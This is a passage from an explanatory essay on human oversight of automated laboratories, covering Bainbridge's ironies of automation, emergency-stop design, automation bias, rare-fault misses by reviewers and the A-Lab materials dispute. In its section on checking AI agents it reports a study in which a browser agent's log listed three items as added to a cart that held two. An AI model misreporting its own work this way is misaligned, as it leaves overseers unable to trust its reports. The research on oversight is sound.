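Noticing a fault can take much longer than this if the automation hides it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it. For example, as deposits build up in a cooling system, the controller may keep opening the cooling valve to hold the temperature at 80 °C. The supervisor sees a problem only once the valve is fully open and cooling can't increase any further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual adjustments as well as unusual results, and to fail obviously.

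Diagnosis is slow because a supervisor who has been busy with something else must first learn what the process is doing. Bainbridge describes manual operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but a supervisor taking over after a failure may have only a few minutes.

### What a stop button should do

The quickest response is often to stop everything, which avoids most of the diagnosis. This is usually sensible for a robot moving liquids between plates. But cutting the power to the reactor would stop the cooling and the stirrer without stopping the reaction. Hot spots could then form away from the thermometer. If the ingredients are two liquids that don't mix, they might separate and react more slowly. This would look like an improvement, but restarting the stirrer would bring all the unreacted material together.

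Extra cooling can also make matters worse if the feed is still running, because unreacted reagent builds up when the mixture is too cold.

A stop command for this reactor should instead close the feed valve and keep the stirrer, cooling and thermometer working. If the temperature still rises, the system might add a substance that halts the reaction, or drain the contents into a large tank of cold liquid. The designers have to build in these responses beforehand, along with measures for a power cut. Springs can close the feed valve and open the cooling valve without power, but the stirrer and pump need a backup supply.

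IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop removes power from the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power, while a category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, which makes sense for a robot arm that might hit someone. If the arm feeds a laboratory reactor, its emergency stop shouldn't also cut power to the reactor's cooling.

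A control meant to recover equipment from a problem can cause another one. The remote-control system that Wu and colleagues built at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a reset that returns a tangled robot arm to a neutral position. The reset doesn't guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions on the way, so the operator has to keep the area clear and watch.

Bainbridge advises that a process should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. A person can stop it if it can safely keep running for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. She says the process shouldn't be built if no automatic response is reliable enough and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

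### Bainbridge's argument

Some processes can't simply be shut down when the automation fails, so somebody has to recover them. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this job while leaving them responsible for it.

She argues that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but make mistakes of their own that become a major source of operating problems. These designers also automate only the tasks they know how to specify. This takes away the easy parts of the operator's job, makes the hard parts harder, and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks, including whatever nobody anticipated.

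The operator then loses the practice that the hard parts require. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a person who ran the plant well ten years ago and has only watched it since may perform like a beginner. When the process swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they misjudged the adjustment.

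Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people recall facts more easily if they use them often. People also learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have.

Supervisors usually take over because something unusual has gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average. But they are likely to be out of practice and overloaded.

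Bainbridge thought that watching an automated process was also difficult. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The job is "very boring but very responsible", and some operators resist it. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual, though she didn't say how well the operators ran it that way.

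Her paper argues from earlier studies and examples from industry rather than from an experiment. It explains why takeovers might fail, but it can't show how often they do or how much automation a plant can add before its operators become worse at recovering from failures.

### Experiments on recovery after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument with a navigation task. Participants chose routes with different amounts of help from an expert system, from none to full automation, and the system then failed. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, because the person has stopped taking part in the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

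Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, meaning how much of the work the machine did. They measured the relationship between automation and performance with Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that performance was worse at every higher degree of automation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
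|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to resume the task manually | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine work and make recovery worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. Their averages measure how consistently performance changed, but not by how much, so a plant manager can't use a tau of −0.34 to work out whether recovery will take ten seconds longer or ten minutes.

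The effect looked much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, as self-driving laboratories do. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for recovery was −0.90, but only two of the six experiments measured recovery.

It is also unclear which part of the task people need to keep doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that people recovered less well from automation failures when they no longer carried out the actions themselves. If that is right, a chemist who still chooses every experiment but leaves the handling to robots could also have trouble taking over when the robots fail.

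The main objection, which Jamieson and Skraaning raise in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, is that 14 of the 18 experiments tested only students. Of the other four, only one, which tested air-traffic controllers, measured performance after a return to manual work, and it found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may be useful for simple work but doubt that the results apply to experts running complicated systems. Their own early results from licensed nuclear operators showed better awareness with more automation.

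Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested for the predicted trade-off with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment hadn't tested the prediction properly. The early nuclear results had a similar gap because they included no figure for performance after a return to manual control.

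Bainbridge's argument could hold even if nuclear operators recover well. Licensed operators practise emergencies in simulators as part of the job, so they may do well because they have had the training she recommended. Few laboratories train anyone to that standard. The student experiments may be a better guide to how a graduate student who has never run the procedure by hand would perform, although a student who built the robot system may know its faults better than anyone.

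### Repairing a laboratory by remote control

The Livermore experiments looked at the last stage of a takeover, in which somebody has to carry out the repair. Wu and colleagues set up three faults for people to fix with a robot arm, using a camera on the arm's wrist and a controller that moves in three dimensions:

- a transfer that had stopped partway, leaving a vial to move to its new holder;
- a missing vial holder, which the operator had to find and put back;
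- a vial that the robot had dropped, which the operator had to pick up at an angle.

The researchers compared two ways of controlling the arm. In the coupled mode, one central knob controlled all six of the arm's movements. In the decoupled mode, the knob controlled four, and separate keys tilted the wrist in the other two directions. Six men with little experience of remote control made 86 attempts, 43 in each mode.

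The average success rate rose from 70.5% in the coupled mode to 80.4% in the decoupled mode. With 43 attempts in each, the difference is only about four successes. The gain was largest for the fallen vial, at 22 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the interrupted transfer and 6 for the missing holder. Successful repairs were also 25.6 seconds faster on average (95% confidence interval about 14 to 37 seconds). The reported p-value of 0.031 is the smallest this test can give with six people, which implies that all six were faster in the decoupled mode. A real advantage is therefore plausible, but results from six beginners are weak evidence of how large it would be for trained staff.

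Even in the better mode, about one attempt in five failed. An attempt could fail because the arm hit something, pushed too hard, stretched too far or left its permitted area.

A second experiment tested whether showing people a path for the arm would help. Eight people each made 12 attempts to steer the arm around obstacles and line up two markers, the first six without guidance. The researchers then demonstrated a direct path and a longer one divided into simple movements, and asked participants to alternate between copying the two.

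Successful attempts took an average of 77 seconds without guidance, 43 seconds with the direct path and 39 seconds with the longer one. But every guided attempt came after six unguided ones, so practice could explain much of the improvement. Participants succeeded in fewer than half of their first two attempts, but everyone was succeeding by the sixth, before they had seen any guidance.

People also didn't follow the longer path closely. It measured 755 millimetres, but on average they moved the arm only 373. Perhaps the demonstration helped them understand the controls, or perhaps they had become better at the task with practice. To tell which, the researchers would need to give some people guidance first or compare the participants with a group that practised without it.

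Participants in both experiments knew what they had to do, so their times cover only the acting stage of a takeover, not discovering a fault or deciding whether a repair is worth attempting.

### Losing a skill, or never learning it

The improvement over six attempts shows how quickly people can learn a narrow task, but the Livermore researchers didn't retest participants months later to see how much they remembered. The best-known recent measurement of skill loss comes from medicine.

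Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

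These were experienced doctors, and a drop of that size within three months would be worrying if the AI caused it. But the study was observational. Different patients came in each period, and the researchers adjusted for some differences, such as age and sex, but couldn't adjust for all of them. They also had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so some other change at the centres may have contributed.

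Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skills but got used to a machine pointing things out, and so searched less carefully without it. A reminder might fix that habit, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither applies directly to a chemist taking over from a robot.

The concern about young scientists is different, because they may never learn the skill. Gonçalves Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, argue that people who start their careers in self-driving laboratories may not acquire the tacit knowledge that comes from doing experiments by hand. Their examples include how a pipette feels when something is wrong, how particular materials behave, and when to distrust an automated result.

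This is Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, and it is plausible. But the article is an opinion piece and has no measurements to support the claim. The colonoscopy study can't support it either, because its doctors had learned to work without AI long before they used it.

Some of the lost skills may not matter. A chemist who supervises robots has less need to know how a pipette feels, provided the robot measures the pressure in its own tips and reports blockages. Judging when to distrust a result is a harder skill to replace. A laboratory could test this skill by giving the same run, with a hidden fault such as a leaking tip, to trainees taught at the bench and trainees taught on an automated system. It could then compare how many in each group find the fault and how long they take.

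### Practising for rare failures

Bainbridge argues that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

Simulators are the obvious way to prepare supervisors to take over. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on one that closely reproduces the real plant. If the clue to a fault is a change over time, such as a valve slowly opening further, the simulator has to show that change, not just a still picture of the control panel. Replaying records of past failures could be a cheap way to practise diagnosis in a self-driving laboratory.

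No simulator can include a fault its designers haven't thought of. Bainbridge therefore argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She noted that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

Scheduled manual work gives people practice on the real equipment. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift. At the ENEOS column, where software cut steam use by about 40%, one manual hour in every twelve would raise steam use by nearly 6% if the whole saving were lost during that hour. That increase may be acceptable for keeping the skill, but at their old pace the operators would make only about four rounds of adjustments in the hour, all of them probably in normal conditions. Regular practice may also not be enough to preserve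 the skill, because the doctors in the colonoscopy study were still doing many examinations without AI when their detection rate fell.

Laboratories can sometimes get useful results from manual practice. Ginkgo's staff tested the best mixtures by hand in tubes, which checked the robots' findings and kept somebody familiar with the reaction. A laboratory could rotate that work among its trainees instead of always giving it to the most experienced person.

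Rehearsing a stop tests the equipment and the people together. The Toronto campaign provided no such test, because nobody used its stop controls. Staff can fill a reactor with water, heat it and press the stop button at different points in the procedure, then check that the feed closes, the stirrer keeps turning and the temperature falls. They should repeat the test with the power off. Water can't reproduce the heat that a real reaction releases, but the test can reveal a valve that sticks or an operator who can't find the right screen. A rehearsal should also include the restart, when unreacted material may still be in the vessel.

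Rehearsal may also make people more willing to stop the process. At Milford Haven, staff tried to keep a unit running when they should have shut it down. A supervisor who has stopped the process ten times and knows how to restart it has less reason to hesitate, as long as managers accept the lost production.

An expert who supports several sites remotely will see faults more often than the staff at any one of them, and so gets more practice. Wu and colleagues showed that such a person could do a good deal without entering the room. Their operator used the robot arm to clean up a simulated chemical spill, tidy glassware and dispose of sharp waste. This was a single demonstration, and they did not measure the operator's performance against that of someone doing the work in person.

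The remote expert still has to catch up on what happened, often with less information than the people on site. A fault in shared software could also bring calls from every site at once. Remote help therefore suits equipment that can wait in a safe state, such as a robot that has dropped a vial. In the reactor example, the expert would have 3.6 minutes to answer the call and understand the problem, so the standby pump should start automatically.

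## Why do reviewers approve errors they could have caught?

Reviewers approve faults they know how to recognise, even though they usually have more time than a supervisor dealing with an overheating reactor and often have all the information they need. For example, a reviewer might approve a protocol that calls for 20 microlitres of enzyme when the right amount is 2. One line of arithmetic would expose the mistake, because the reviewer knows the concentration the reaction needs and the strength of the stock solution is on the page.

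The reviewer may have skipped the arithmetic because the software reported that the protocol had passed its checks. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The reviewer may also have been answering calls from two robots and given less attention to software that had always been right, which researchers call complacency. Or this may have been the ninetieth protocol of the day, and vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something, declines with time.

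The reviewer may instead have anchored on the machine's figure, asking whether 20 microlitres looked plausible rather than working out the amount. A colleague's proposal can have the same effect, so anchoring doesn't depend on trusting machines. Finally, the reviewer may have noticed the error but approved the protocol anyway, because holding it would have made the laboratory lose its afternoon slot on the robots.

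A mistaken approval looks the same in the record whatever caused it, but different causes need different remedies. A break may help a tired reviewer, but it won't help one who is afraid of losing the slot.

### When the machine is usually right

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. It affected both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't eliminate it. Automation bias led people to miss problems the machine hadn't flagged and to follow its advice when it was wrong. Training and instructions didn't prevent this bias.

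The best-known experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for one group and alternated between high and low for another. The constant-reliability group detected about a third of the system's failures, while the other group detected about four fifths. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did much better, so the poor results came from divided attention as well as from trust in the system.

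Checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible because it frees attention for other tasks. It is a mistake only if people check less than the fault rate and the possible loss justify. The experiment doesn't show how much checking was justified, but missing two failures in three is hard to defend when a failure could destroy the engine.

Wrong advice seems to do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process-control task with the help of an automated aid. The aid worked perfectly several times, then disappeared for some people and gave others a wrong diagnosis. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. When an answer is missing, the reviewer at least knows there is work to do. Laboratory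 software that can't verify a volume should therefore leave the box empty instead of filling it with a guess.

Declining vigilance probably affects supervisors more than reviewers. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, people in the classic vigilance experiments looked for signals that soon vanished, while someone screening images can look at each one for as long as they like. A tired reviewer likewise still has time to find a fault, but may stop looking too soon.

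### Faults that hardly ever occur

Reviewers also miss faults because faults are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects, similar to X-rays of suitcases. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses may have happened because people pressed the button too quickly. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people do this because they get used to answering "absent". Participants caught many of their own mistakes when they could correct their last answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

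Professionals have the same difficulty. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that experienced mammogram readers tested by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common, though they had the necessary skill in both settings.

Detection can fall much further for the rarest targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Laboratory reviewers might see some kind of fault every week and still have little chance of catching a particular one that occurs once in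 two years.

People don't always miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Reviewers may therefore still catch an obvious fault, such as an empty volume field, even if it rarely occurs.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They separated sensitivity (how well a person can tell a target from everything else) from the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before saying that a target is present). Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards "absent" (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which means that people wanted more evidence before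 reporting targets they could still distinguish.

The real shift is probably smaller. The smaller studies reported larger effects, which can mean that researchers published mainly striking results, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data. The effect was also larger when people learned after every picture whether they were right, and few reviewers get such feedback. Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem.

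### A thousand protocols

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 protocols, of which 10 are faulty. The reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore flags about 57 protocols, of which only 7 are faulty, and approves the other 3 faulty ones.

Only about one flag in eight is right. Each of the 50 wrong flags causes a delay and perhaps irritates a colleague. The 3 approved faults may never be discovered, or may surface weeks later as a failed run that nobody connects with the review. The reviewer therefore hears a great deal about unnecessary flags and almost nothing about missed faults. Reviewers could easily learn the same reluctance from this as people did in the experiments, although the feedback there was somewhat different.

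Signal detection theory, which Caruso and colleagues use, can estimate what that reluctance costs. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of faulty protocols the reviewer flags, F is the share of sound ones they flag, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17. If the reviewer becomes more cautious about flagging but no worse at telling faulty protocols from sound ones, d′ stays the same and H and F fall together. The last column assumes, as in the earlier checkpoint example, that catching a fault saves $20,000 and a false flag costs $1,000.

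| Sound protocols flagged | Total flags | Flags that are right | Faults caught | Faults passed | Saving, before review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57 | 12% | 7.0 | 3.0 | $90,500 |
| 1% | 14 | 31% | 4.4 | 5.6 | $77,600 |
| 0.2% | 4 | 55% | 2.4 | 7.6 | $45,900 |

The reviewer now misses almost eight faults in ten, up from three, and the saving has halved. But a manager who looked only at the flags would think the reviewer was improving, because more of the flags are correct and fewer runs stop unnecessarily.

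Approvals would also look excellent in every row. Even in the bottom row, more than 99% of approved protocols are sound, but 99% of all submitted protocols were sound before review.

### When a person makes the final choice

A person who reviews a machine's decisions can also make them worse, by overruling it when it is right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

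Much depended on which one that was. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from the same study show the difference:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

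Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement over the system's. If so, a reviewer who knows less than the system may approve its errors and reject some of its good work. Explanations and confidence scores, which developers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference on average.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers do when they approve or reject a protocol. Still, the average is a poor argument for removing the reviewer, because most of these experiments measured accuracy or quality across many cases, while a laboratory may employ a reviewer mainly to prevent one expensive mistake. The experiments also predate agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

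### Checking the work of AI agents

In newer experiments, people check such agents, mostly on computer tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes introduced a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

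The researchers also recorded where people looked and what they did, which helps explain the misses. Some people ran only general checks, others never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and others saw such evidence but misread it. Only the last group needed help interpreting the results. The rest missed the defect because a passed check had seemed like enough.

Interviews with 12 regular AI users before the experiment suggest that people sometimes skip checks on purpose. Some said they chose to check less when the stakes were low or they were short of time. One called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised how little they had checked only after something went wrong, such as when they found that an article the AI had cited did not exist.

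People can also trust an agent's account of its work over the work itself. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent was supposed to put a pizza in a shopping cart. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the agent's log listed three items as added. The participant believed the log, although the cart on the screen held only two.

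Results were worse on harder tasks. When people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent's log contained plenty of information, but participants found it long and repetitive.

The researchers then redesigned the display to set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the old display were. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to assume that a clearer display leads to better decisions.

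*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and should supervise agents while they work. That would help with errors that leave no trace in the result, but it would also divide reviewers' attention, which is what made people miss engine failures in 1993. Seeing more of the process can even mislead reviewers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three summaries, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

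These are small studies of people doing unfamiliar tasks, and none involved a laboratory robot. But their results are consistent with the much larger test in which Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands.

### Changing how people review

The extra work a remedy requires is easier to judge in hours. Suppose each of the 1,000 protocols takes five minutes to review, for a total of about 83 hours. The extra times below are assumed, not measured.

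| Change | Evidence that it helps | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the machine's answer | Reduced reliance on wrong advice in an experiment | 50 hours, at three minutes each |
| Give a written reason | Indirect, from experiments on accountability | 17 hours, at one minute each |
| Add a second reader | Mixed | 83 hours |
| Wait before approving | Did not remove the rare-target effect | 8 hours, at 30 seconds each |
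| Allow the last approval to be withdrawn | Helped in simple searches | Very little |
| Rotate reviewers | Plausible for tiredness, doubtful for rare faults | Handover time |
| Protect the authority to stop | Little direct measurement | Delays from false flags |

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion is among the best-supported remedies. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including this one, with 199 participants. People made to think first followed wrong suggestions less often than those who only received an explanation with the answer. Participants also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so a laboratory that adopts one should expect complaints.

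To judge a whole protocol independently, a reviewer would have to write their own, which would defeat the purpose of the software. They could instead write down two or three critical quantities before opening the proposal. Someone who had just written "2 microlitres of enzyme" would be unlikely to accept 20 microlitres.

Requiring a reason makes the reviewer answerable for the decision. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. Approvals should require a reason as well as rejections, because otherwise approving becomes the easy option, as Sterz and colleagues warned about reports on overrides. The reason also needs to contain something the reviewer had to find, such as the calculated volume, because a reviewer can type "looks fine" without checking anything.

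Rotation gives people a rest, but a new reviewer may soon learn that faults are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, began each part of their first experiment with 50 practice searches so that people could adjust to how rarely targets appeared. If 50 searches are enough, then within a day a new reviewer might become reluctant to flag anything. Changing the reviewers' work may help more than rotating them. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, operators become less complacent if they sometimes get control back, so a laboratory could have its reviewers occasionally write a protocol themselves.

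Two readers who each caught 70% of the faults independently would catch 91% between them, and the number of false flags would rise from about 50 to 97. But readers who see the same reassuring summary aren't independent and will tend to miss the same faults. Becker and colleagues report that a second reader helped in some experiments but not in others. They also report that the rare-target effect persisted when people had to wait before answering, were shown which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, or saw each picture split in two. Planted errors have worked better, though *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found them no more effective than a second reader.

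Asking reviewers a different question may work better than giving them more time. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the rare-target effect, but the effect returned when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A laboratory could ask a reviewer to pick the most doubtful protocol in every batch of 20, then have someone recalculate its volumes or run it with water. This would require 50 tests per 1,000 protocols, slightly fewer than the 57 flags in the example. But if a batch contained two faulty protocols, one would get through. Nobody seems to have tried the method on laboratory protocols.

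Incentives can also shift what people report. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still affected detection more than reward did. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too willing to report cancer. A laboratory could trace each failed run back to its review and tell the reviewer, without exaggeration, which faults got through.

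None of this helps if the reviewer sees the fault but is afraid to hold the work. Managers can protect the reviewer's authority to stop work by treating false flags as expected. They should expect the reviewer in the example to hold about 50 sound protocols in every thousand and leave room for those delays in the robots' schedule. If the number drops to ten, they should find out whether the reviewer has become more accurate or has learned not to raise concerns.

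## What can a reviewer judge without following the reasoning?

An attentive reviewer with the authority to reject a protocol may still be unable to understand why the software proposed it. Three different obstacles can cause this, although people often blame it on AI being a "black box".

The reasoning may be hidden. A neural network chooses a catalyst by combining a very large number of learned weights, which a person can rarely translate into chemical reasons. A supplier may also keep its software's workings secret. In other cases the reasoning is visible but too long or too specialised for the reviewer to follow. The Toronto agent made 465 tool calls in one small campaign. The system may also give a short, clear explanation that doesn't describe how it reached the decision.

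More time or a more expert reviewer helps with a long record, but not when there is no record. Careful reading of a false account can make matters worse, because the account may be very convincing.

### Checking the answer instead

Reviewers can sometimes avoid all these obstacles by checking the result. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers without knowing how the program found them. The AutoDNA researchers could similarly compare the recovered data with the original file.

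Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that the strength of such a check depends on whether the evaluator is independent, reliable and grounded in the world. A formal proof checker can establish that a proof satisfies the stated rules. A self-driving laboratory can establish that it met a target under its own experimental criteria, but that isn't enough to show that it has discovered a new material. Li calls the shift from the supported claim to the stronger one "claim drift". The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens.

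Physical results are often harder to check than a multiplication. A test may cost a lot, use up the only sample, or take months, for example to show how a catalyst degrades. The machine under review may also be the one that interprets the test. The Toronto researchers avoided this last problem by analysing the instrument's peaks separately from their agent, but the A-Lab's first results depended heavily on the laboratory's own analysis.

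### The A-Lab's 41 new materials

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from databases of calculated structures at the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. The researchers called the products novel and said that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets before.

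The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which an instrument directs X-rays at a powder and records the angles at which they emerge most strongly. A crystalline compound gives a pattern of peaks, and a mixture gives several overlapping patterns.

Software interpreted each pattern in two stages. First, a neural network compared it with simulated patterns for the target and for known compounds containing the same elements. The researchers had no measured pattern for the target, so they simulated one from its calculated structure. The network ran 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off. The answer was the compound that came up most often, and the confidence score was the share of runs that produced it.

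The second stage was Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, and estimates how much of each compound the powder contains. An AI agent did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues explain in their supplement that they rewarded it for reducing a single number that measures the mismatch. They trained the agent on eight patterns from samples of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two others, where it recovered the expected proportions.

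The A-Lab kept trying recipes until the analysis indicated that the target made up more than half of the powder, or until it ran out of recipes. When the automated refinement fitted poorly, people analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes replaced the predicted crystal structure with a less orderly version.

### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised problems with the analysis on social media soon after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then suggested they examine it together. The result was Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They considered the original 41 compounds, plus two that the researchers had obtained by regrinding or reheating failed samples, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

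Their most common objection concerned the arrangement of atoms. If magnesium and nickel share one kind of position in a crystal, they can fill those positions in a fixed arrangement (ordered) or at random (disordered). The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that can't represent a position as part magnesium and part nickel, so every target was ordered. Many were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form.

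X-ray diffraction can sometimes distinguish between ordered and disordered versions of a compound. In a compound of magnesium, manganese, nickel and oxygen, ordering the metals should raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the intensity of the strongest peak. The A-Lab's ordered model greatly overestimated that peak, which suggests that the metals were disordered.

Other cases were harder. For a compound of magnesium, vanadium, copper and oxygen, the main sign of ordering would have been a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the data began at 10. For one containing lead, antimony and tin, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues could explain the measurements with tin oxide and a known compound related to the pigment Naples yellow.

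They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes:

| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| The model fitted the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A database of known crystals already contained the compound | 3 |

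Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, or 5%. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

Their analysis also had limits. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs, didn't have the instrument settings, and didn't claim their fits were definitive. Showing that known compounds can explain a pattern also doesn't prove that the new one is absent. But they argued that anyone claiming a new material has to show why known materials explain the evidence less well, and they found that the A-Lab paper hadn't done this.

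### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World reports that he supplied more data that he said confirmed the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

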